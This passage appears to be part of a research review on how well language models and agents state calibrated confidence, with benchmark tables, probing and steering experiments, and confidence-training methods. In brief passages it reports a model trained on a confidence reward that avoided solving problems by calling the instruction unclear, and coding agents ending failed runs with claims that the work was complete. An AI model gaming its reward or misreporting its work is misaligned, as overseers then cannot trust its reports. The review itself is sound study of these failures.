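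Fifteen models answered every question three times. The prompt asked for a letter and a confidence rating, given as a whole number from 0 to 100, and explained that 25 means guessing at random. A volunteer also answered all the questions, with internet access and one minute for each.

The main measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives 0.1875. The last column shows a harder comparison, the score of a model that always states its own average accuracy $a$. Its Brier score is $a(1-a)$, and its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors.

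| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.141 | 0.188 |
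| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for partly different reasons. Opus's score is 43% better than it would be if the model stated the same confidence every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's is 28% better, so more of Gemini 3.1 Pro's score comes from being right more often. The stated confidence of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 is no better than a constant, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's is much worse.

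ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that larger models and more reasoning generally improve calibration. The evidence for this is uneven. GPT-5 Standard, High and Low are the same model with different amounts of reasoning, and the highest setting did no better than the standard one. GPT-5 Low also had a worse score than the smaller Mini and Nano. Flash-Lite was among the newest models tested.

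On the questions that nobody could answer, the models mostly stated about 25% confidence. Even Flash-Lite did, although it stated 80% or more for many wrong answers elsewhere. A threshold at 50% would have escalated most of these questions for any of the models. Oddly, the better models chose the right option much more often than one time in four, so their stated confidence was too low. The right options were perhaps more plausible than the author intended, though the volunteer answered only 28% of the questions correctly.

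This result may not carry over to an agent's work. The prompt gave the models the confidence level to state for a guess, and a question about a kiosk on a certain day is obviously unanswerable. When the purchasing agent has to fill in a missing tax number, no prompt gives it the right confidence level for a guess. Mixing the categories also inflates the overall scores, since a model can do well by stating 25% on kiosk questions and 95% on calculations even if it can't tell which calculations are wrong.

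Some models refused to answer instead of stating low confidence. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions. Across all models, most refusals were to questions about words from books, often for copyright reasons. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treated a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, but a company could escalate it instead.

Developers have since replaced several of these models. Anthropic, for example, has released Claude Opus 5. A new version can also abstain less often than the one before it. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model abstains from factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. If a company sent cases to a manager only when the model abstained, this upgrade would send the manager fewer cases and let more errors through.

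### High figures whatever the accuracy

Small models do much worse. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared stated confidence with token probability on the same questions. They tested five open models with about 3 to 7.6 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test with ten options per question. After each answer, they used a second prompt to ask the model for its confidence as a probability between 0 and 1.

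| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, token probability | Calibration error, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. The table therefore implies that average stated confidence ranged from about 85% for Llama to 98% for Mistral, on questions the models usually got wrong. Every model was still overconfident when asked for a percentage instead of a decimal. On four easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probability and sometimes worse, so the worst failures came on the harder questions, where a warning would have been most useful.

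The token probability figures are less certain than they look, because the calibration error changed by 0.149 on average depending on how the probabilities were normalized. The audit also doesn't report how well either score ranked right answers above wrong ones on MMLU-Pro.

Stated confidence is unusable if the program can't find a number in the model's output. With one wording of the task, Mistral 7B gave a readable number for only 0.2% of film-review sentences and 0.6% of news articles. With most other wordings, it gave one at least 80% of the time. An operator who treats a missing number as high confidence could stop detecting unfamiliar tasks after a small change to the prompt.

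Writing a long answer first doesn't make a model's stated confidence much more reliable. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected 685,000 responses to science and maths questions from up to 20 models. Responses averaged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic to 2,403 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models then stated the probability that their answer was correct. Instruction-tuned models gave only a few different values, mostly high ones, and these had no visible relation to accuracy, so recalibration couldn't make them useful as a trigger. OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did slightly better on the hardest questions.

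P(True) failed in the same way, with most values close to 1. Only agreement between ten sampled answers was well calibrated. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this measure would fail if the model repeated the same error across samples, but they saw no sign that this was a systematic problem on their multiple-choice and arithmetic tasks.

### An internal estimate that the stated figure misses

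A model's internal values can contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answer every question 50 times to measure how often it was right. A linear probe then predicted this success rate from the model's internal values at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. For Qwen2.5 7B, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.80.

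They fitted a second probe to the confidence the model stated when asked only for that. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of internal values, and the cosine similarity between the two directions (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles) stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Moving the internal values along one direction therefore hardly changes the other probe's reading. Two random directions in such a large space would also be almost at right angles, but the team also compared groups of ten directions, which were about as far apart as random groups.

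The prompt also made a difference. When the model had only to rate its confidence, the difference between its internal values for high and low confidence pointed partly the same way as the difference for high and low accuracy, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but that name may be too strong. They recorded the values at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning, so the request for both was apparently enough to lower the similarity.

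They then changed the stated confidence directly by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's internal values while it writes. They computed the vector by taking the model's average internal values when its stated confidence was high and subtracting the average when it was low. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, varying the steering strength moved Mistral's average stated confidence between 23% and 99%.

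To improve calibration, a program first uses the probe to estimate the model's chance of solving a question. It then looks up the steering strength that usually produces that figure, and applies it while the model states its confidence. The model solves the problem in a separate run, so steering can't affect the solution. These are the calibration errors on MATH:

| Model | Stated confidence | After steering |
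|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

The improvement is large, but it is in estimating how often the model gets a question right, not whether a particular answer is right. The team averaged 50 stated confidence figures per question and tested calibration only on MATH. An operator who can read a model's internal values could skip the steering and use the probe's estimate as the trigger. Steering is useful mainly when the figure has to appear in the model's own text, such as in a message to the manager.

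### Training models to state better figures

Developers can also train a model to state more accurate confidence. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training makes the outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The usual confidence reward subtracts the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the average penalty is

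$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Exaggerating or understating the chance costs reward in the long run.

Training a model on confidence alone can teach it to avoid solving problems. Li and colleagues found this when they trained a model first on accuracy and then only on confidence. When asked for a simple trigonometric value, the model said the instruction was unclear and stated a confidence of 0.005. This response earns a high confidence reward because it is certain to be wrong and the stated confidence is close to zero.

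CoCA trains a model's answers and its stated confidence together, and has the model state its confidence before the answer. The model attempts each question several times, and its target confidence is the share of attempts it got right. The confidence reward applies only to the confidence tokens, and the reward for a correct answer applies only to the answer tokens. Applying both rewards to the whole response lowered the AUROC on programming from 0.74 to 0.52.

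In *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), the model states its confidence twice, once before reasoning and once after answering. The target for the first statement is again the share of attempts that are right. The target for the second is 1 if that particular answer is right and 0 otherwise. The purchasing agent gets the rebate right six times in eight, so the first target is 0.75 on every attempt, while the second is 1 on six attempts and 0 on two.

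### When the task changes

Both teams trained their models only on maths and then tested them on other subjects, which is the situation an operator faces with an unfamiliar task. CoCA gave these results with two Qwen2.5 models:

| Model and questions | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, CoCA | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, CoCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, maths | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
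| 3B, programming | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 3B, factual | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 7B, maths | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 7B, programming | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 7B, factual | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

A probe trained on the internal values of a similar 7B model ranked maths answers better than CoCA, with an AUROC of 0.84, but its AUROC fell to 0.62 on programming and 0.64 on factual questions. Li and colleagues also tested the average probability of the question's tokens, which is close to input perplexity. On maths its AUROC was 0.32, so the model was wrong more often when it gave the question's text a higher probability.

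Finlay and colleagues trained CALIBER on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They tested the confidence stated after the answer, here for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters:

| Model and questions | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, CALIBER | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
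| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30B, maths | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

The maths figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the team used the same test questions to choose which saved copy of each model to report. On GPQA, the 7B model's calibration error fell by more than three quarters while its AUROC stayed the same. It had learned to state lower confidence on hard science questions, but its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, both models were right only about 5% of the time. If they were overconfident at every confidence level, their average stated confidence was still about 35%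 and 45%.

Reasoning changed the model's stated confidence only a little. On the three unfamiliar tests, the 7B model's confidence rose by about 5 points on average from the first statement to the second when the answer was right, and fell by about 4 when it was wrong. Matching each statement to its own target still seems worthwhile, since swapping the targets raised the 30B model's calibration error on GPQA from 0.025 to 0.143.

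Training for correct answers alone made confidence less useful. The 7B model's AUROC on maths fell from 0.644 to 0.502, and the 30B model's from 0.609 to 0.528. A simplified version of CoCA did not reward the two parts of the response separately. With the 30B model, its calibration error on maths was low, at 0.023, but its AUROC was 0.508, which is close to chance and which a check of calibration alone would have missed.

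Wang and colleagues provide a broader comparison. They trained Qwen3-8B on maths with five confidence methods, including CoCA, and tested each on eight maths datasets and eight of general questions:

| Training | AUROC, maths | AUROC, general | Calibration error, maths | Calibration error, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Correct answers only | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
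| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| ReDoubt | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| CoCA | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| DCPO | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| C3RL | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

Outside maths, most methods still reduced the calibration error considerably, but the best AUROC was only about 0.04 above that of the untrained model. If scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of right answers catches about 36% of wrong ones at an AUROC of 0.82 and about 17% at 0.69.

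Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the confidence levels that models state before this training starts. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses stated confidence below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model writes, and the team proved that the pressure from training to state a figure more or less often is proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model states 0.3 once in a thousand attempts, training barely changes how often it does so. After RLCR training, accuracy was 39% lower on one hard maths test than on an easier one, while average confidence was only about 10% lower.

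Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples of its own answers with confidence figures spread evenly over the scale, then applies reinforcement learning as before. With RLCR, adding the preliminary training raised the AUROC on general questions from 0.69 to 0.71 and cut the calibration error from 0.31 to 0.18. The best combination, with ReDoubt, had an AUROC of 0.74. The preliminary training alone nearly halved the calibration error but lowered the AUROC on general questions from 0.66 to 0.61.

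If the purchasing company trained its agent's stated confidence on past invoices, it could reasonably expect that confidence to be reliable on similar invoices. On its first requests to change suppliers' bank details, the agent might state suitably lower confidence, but these results give little reason to expect higher confidence on the requests it handles correctly than on those it gets wrong.

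## Agents estimating their own success on long tasks

To process one invoice, the purchasing agent may have to find the order, check the delivery note, write to the supplier about a missing item, calculate the amount due, make the payment and update the accounts. The manager wants to know whether the whole job will succeed, preferably before the agent pays. In the experiments below, an estimate is good if it ranks successful runs above failed ones. None of these experiments tests whether the task was unfamiliar.

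### What many steps add

An agent's wrong step changes what it works with in later steps, unlike a wrong answer in a series of separate questions. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the agent can't repair errors, a 50-step task succeeds only about 61% of the time.

Agents can repair many errors, but repairs use up steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ALFWorld, a simulated household, with at most 50 steps for each chore. The simulation's planning program calculates how many steps remain to the goal, which shows exactly when an agent first moved away from it. In runs with an error, the first one came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama 3.1 8B. Both agents stated about 85% confidence in the action that caused it. In about 60% of these runs the agent later got back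 to where it had been, yet only 10% of them succeeded with Qwen and 8% with Llama. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent undoing errors. Hard chores probably contribute too, since they cause both more errors and more failures.

Users and tools also add uncertainty. Oh and colleagues studied this on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customers' requests and a second language model plays the customer. Because the customer is a model, the true probability of each of its messages can be computed, and the agent's model estimated it badly. A separate model, prompted to predict the conversation as a neutral observer, came closer in many cases. The purchasing agent's token probabilities also poorly predict whether a supplier will reply that the goods are out of stock.

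An agent can also reduce its uncertainty by asking questions. Oh and colleagues argue that an agent that infers what a customer wants without asking often appears more confident than one that asks, although the one that asks tends to do better. Adding up uncertainty over the steps does not account for this.

Semantic entropy is hard to apply to long agent tasks because it would require several complete runs of the same job. If the job includes paying a supplier, for example, a company can't make the payment ten times to see whether the results agree.

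### Why good estimates for each step are not enough

Lin and colleagues show that multiplying an agent's confidence in each step can give the wrong probability of success for the whole job, even if every confidence figure is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a job has two steps, one coin toss decides both, and each step succeeds on only one side of the coin. The right confidence for each step is 50%, so the product is 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads, the job succeeds 50% of the time, and if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the job never succeeds.

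The effect is smaller with more ordinary numbers. Suppose the purchasing agent reads the amount correctly on 90 of 100 invoices and picks the correct account on 90. The product of the two rates is 81%, whichever invoices it gets wrong.

| Where the errors fall | Invoices with both steps right |
|---|---|
| On the same 10 invoices | 90 |
| Independently of each other | 81 on average |
| On 20 different invoices | 80 |

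With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two outcomes,

$$\Pr(\text{both right}) = p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The confidence figures for each step don't include $\rho$. On ALFWorld, errors tended to occur in the same runs. Multiplying the Qwen agent's actual success rates at each step gave a 49% chance of completing 20 steps without an error, but 62% of runs did so. For 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

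Multiplying stated confidence usually errs in the opposite direction, overestimating success, because overconfidence compounds. If an agent states 95% confidence for each of four independent steps but gets each right 80% of the time, the product of its stated figures is 81%, but it completes all four steps only 41% of the time. Lin and colleagues found errors of this size on chains of four maths or trivia questions, where calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions to 0.36 to 0.53 on whole chains. In the one condition where mistakes measurably clustered, compounded overconfidence contributed 0.47 to the error, about ten times as much as the clustering.

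The product also assumes that one failed step ruins the job, which isn't true of an agent that can retry. An operator therefore needs an estimate of the final outcome that accounts for everything that has happened so far.

### Scores averaged over a conversation

Oh and colleagues averaged the scores over all the agent's turns instead of multiplying them. Each agent made one attempt at each of 114 retail tasks, such as returning an order, and 114 telecom tasks, such as restoring a phone's mobile data. The table below includes token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. This differs from semantic entropy, which the team did not measure.

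| Agent and tasks | Success rate | AUROC, log-perplexity | AUROC, token entropy | AUROC, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

The correlation with success was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks. Kimi failed just four telecom tasks, so the last row provides very little evidence. The prompt also asked whether the current response was correct, and an agent can give a series of reasonable responses without solving the customer's problem.

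The trend in uncertainty during a conversation was no more useful than the average. On telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

### One hundred coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents directly about the final outcome. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of demanding changes to real software projects. The changes involve an average of 107 lines in about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and automated tests determined whether each attempt succeeded.

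A second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimated the first agent's probability of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the first agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch (the set of changes to the code). It could never run the tests. Its estimates may differ from those the first agent would have given.

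| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after (95% interval) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

All three models predicted success at least twice as often as they achieved it. Across all the methods tested, 62% of the success estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

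The estimates made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than those made afterwards, even though the models had more information by then. With so few successes, the intervals are wide, and none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. Kaddour and colleagues consider the pattern suggestive because it appears in all three models. The evidence is stronger that the estimates made after the work were of little use. If estimates for good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 means that a cutoff that sends 20% of the good patches to a person would catch only about 29% of the bad ones.

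One task shows how seeing a finished patch can raise confidence without good reason. An agent had to add a new dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was not knowing the exact name that Chromium, the underlying browser software, uses for the setting. Afterward, it saw a patch that added the setting and handled the relevant software version. It described the logic as sound and raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

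Any finished patch has to name the setting, and a reader can't tell from the patch alone whether Chromium accepts that name. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that the plausible code drew attention away from the difficulty of the task. A payment form could affect the purchasing agent's estimate in the same way, because it looks complete once every field is filled, even if the account number belongs to another supplier.

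### Confidence that falls whether or not the work succeeds

The estimates during the work looked more promising at first, because they fell as the agents went on:

| Model | Average estimate at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps | AUROC at the same points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

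Confidence fell on 71% of the tasks with GPT and on 97% with Claude. But it fell on both successful and failed tasks, and the average confidence of the two groups stayed within five points of each other. Claude's estimates fell more on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points). Its calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21 over the same period, but only because the lower estimates were closer to its true success rate. An operator who interrupted Claude whenever its estimate dropped below 50% would probably have let most runs continue early on and stopped most of them later, including those that would have succeeded.

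In an earlier experiment, confidence moved the other way. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models work on SWE-bench Verified, another set of coding tasks, and asked each model to estimate its chance of success after every tool call. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it progressed, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four of the ten models ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after submitting their work than after the first step. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

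The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the difference in the question may have affected the results as much. Kaddour prompted a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in someone else's unfinished work, which encourages doubt. So a rise or fall in confidence doesn't necessarily reflect how the work is going.

Showing a model its past failures makes it more cautious but barely improves its ability to tell which tasks it can do. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in a row. The models gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure, and they could decline any job. They could solve about half of the jobs on offer. By the ninth offer, every model still predicted success more than half the time on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline many more jobs and earned more as a result, but it got no better at telling which jobs it could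 do.

### Looking for bugs and correcting the average

Kaddour and colleagues also tried another prompt, which told the agent reviewing the finished work to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. In one task, a one-line patch for the library catalogue OpenLibrary added a field to a list. The ordinary reviewer found the patch plausible and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and estimated 25%. The patch failed, but in a different task the bug-hunting reviewer gave 85% to a patch that also failed.

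| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted success, bug-hunting review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Calibration error, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error, bug-hunting review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| AUROC, bug-hunting review | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Bug-hunting cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review. It lowered GPT's estimates of success by about the same amount on good patches (11 points) as on bad ones (12 points), so the ranking of patches didn't improve. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points on good patches and 16 on bad ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. This suggests that those two models found real faults, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure.

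A company can lower overconfident figures without paying for another review. In Platt scaling, it fits an S-shaped curve to past cases, which converts a stated figure $s$ into a corrected probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

This cut the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01. But as long as $a$ is positive, a higher estimate always gets a higher corrected value, so the ranking of cases and the AUROC stay the same. Suppose GPT gives a bad patch an estimate of 90% and a good one 60%, and the correction turns these into 37% and 32%. Both are now close to GPT's true success rate of 35%, but the bad patch still ranks above the good one.

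If the original estimates contain almost no information, the best-fitting curve is nearly flat and gives every task about the same probability. Even that would improve on the probabilities the models stated. Predicting 35% for every GPT task gives a Brier score of 0.23, while the best of GPT's own methods scored 0.31.

Asking another model for a second opinion may not correct overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, and all the ratings were too high. Before starting work, the three models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these unanimous predictions were right.

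### A baseline that knows only the step number

Embedding distance and semantic entropy sometimes did no better than counting words or digits. For a long task, the simplest such baseline is the number of steps taken so far. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that the whole task would succeed, and compared the answers with the predictions of a simple model that used only the step number. They used ALFWorld and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Agents had at most six steps for each HotpotQA question.

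| Agent and task | Success rate | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.125 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.209 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.650 | 0.009 |

The small difference in AUROC on HotpotQA could be due to chance. On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better, because successful agents finish early and failing ones continue until the step limit. An agent still working at step 45 is therefore probably failing. Agents averaged 16 steps on the easiest type of chore and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest they averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time.

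The agents' stated confidence didn't reflect this. Llama's average rose from roughly 60% in the first ten steps to at least 83% in the last ten, when hardly any of the remaining runs would succeed. This rise probably explains much of Llama's AUROC of 0.293, since the calculation compares stated confidence from early and late steps. Qwen's stated confidence on the same task was 12 points too low at the start and 42 points too high at the end.

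Lin and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model than Qwen. Its runs averaged only 2.7 steps, so the step number was useless for ranking them (0.495), and stated confidence did better. But that confidence had a calibration error of 0.248, about twice Qwen's, and Gemini also became more overconfident towards the end of its runs.

Here too, recalibration made the estimates look more reliable than they were. On ALFWorld, it reduced Llama's calibration error to less than 0.001 by changing nearly every estimate to 11%, the average success rate over all the steps. The recalibrated estimates had an AUROC of 0.498, which is about chance level. On HotpotQA, it cut Qwen's error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence in the last steps almost unchanged. Estimates that are too low in early steps and too high in late ones partly cancel in an overall average,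 so a company has to check the late steps separately.

A rule based on the length of a run works only if agents stop when they have finished. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) told agents how long to work on each of 222 tasks. When the requested time was 16 times longer, GPT-6 Astra worked 12 times longer on the same task and Claude Fable 5.1 only 1.9 times longer. In 14 of 158 reviewed Astra runs, the agent appeared to finish and then waited. If the purchasing company set a step or time limit for its agent and later told the agent to spend an hour on each invoice, a long run might no longer be a sign of trouble.

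### A clear signal at the end of a search

Stated confidence did much better in another study, but only at the end of a run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models, from Qwen3.5-27B to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, on hard questions that agents could research on the web. At the last step, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any score based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60, and even after 90% of the steps none reached 0.70. At the halfway point, agents stated 77% confidence on average, but only 31% of their runs went on to succeed.

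Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to changes of direction. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence gradually fell from 70% to 55% during searches that it soon abandoned. It then found a promising name, and its confidence rose to 95% as it confirmed the details. The early estimates were based on searches that had no bearing on the answer. On one of the two sets of web questions, the agent changed direction in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run.

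The study also includes perplexity and semantic entropy. For the two models on which the team tested every score, the average AUROCs at the end of a run were:

| Score | Complete runs needed | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy, counting answers | 8 | 0.82 |
| Output perplexity | 1 | 0.75 |
| Semantic entropy, weighted by probability | 8 | 0.67 |

Semantic entropy works on long research tasks if the program counts answers, but it takes eight times the compute and is available only after all the runs have ended. Perplexity's scores varied widely between models. For Kimi K2.6 they were between 0.53 and 0.58, while those for stated confidence stayed near 0.80.

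These results are far better than those for the finished patches in Kaddour's experiment. One likely reason is that an agent at the end of a search has seen whether a page matches the clues, whereas the patch reviewers couldn't run the code. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands and see the results, three of the models reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end and 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. Li and colleagues suggest that agents are less likely to abandon an approach because commands leave lasting changes, so their early confidence refers to work that still matters at the end.

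On the research tasks, flagging every run in which the agent's final confidence was below 90% caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. That second figure is high partly because 62% of all runs failed. If only 5% of a company's jobs failed, and the detector caught the same share of failures and flagged the same share of successes, only about one in five flagged jobs would have failed.

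An operator has to ask an agent to estimate its success, because the agent's closing message is not a reliable sign of it. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models in the coding program Claude Code, in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

The purchasing agent's last step also comes after the payment. The company could ask the agent how confident it is just before it pays. By then the agent has matched the order and calculated the amount, but there is still time to call the manager. The company would need to test on its own invoices whether confidence is as informative at that point as at the end of the job.

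### Training on the final outcome

The scores so far come from models that were not specifically trained to predict their success on long tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) instead fits a simple estimator to 48 features of a whole run, including how confidence changes between steps. It argues that averages and last-step token probabilities discard too much information.

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained the agent's stated confidence directly. The reward depended on the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, as in the training on single questions, but the outcome used for every step was the success or failure of the whole task. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B and learned from recorded runs in ALFWorld, the text-based environment TextWorld and the simulated shop WebShop.

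| Environment | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained | AUROC, step number and output length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 |

Training improved the confidence estimates in all three environments, but in two of them a model given only the step number and output length still did better. After Hathidara controlled for these two variables, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, so it contained information beyond them.

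In a further test, a live agent attempted each ALFWorld task several times, which let Hathidara separate hard tasks from unlucky attempts. Training reduced the agent's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, and from the first step the agent was less confident on tasks it would usually fail. It was much worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. After similar training, the purchasing agent might state low confidence on every invoice with foreign tax, and the manager would still have to find the wrong ones herself.

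## Whether a high failure score means that help is worth calling

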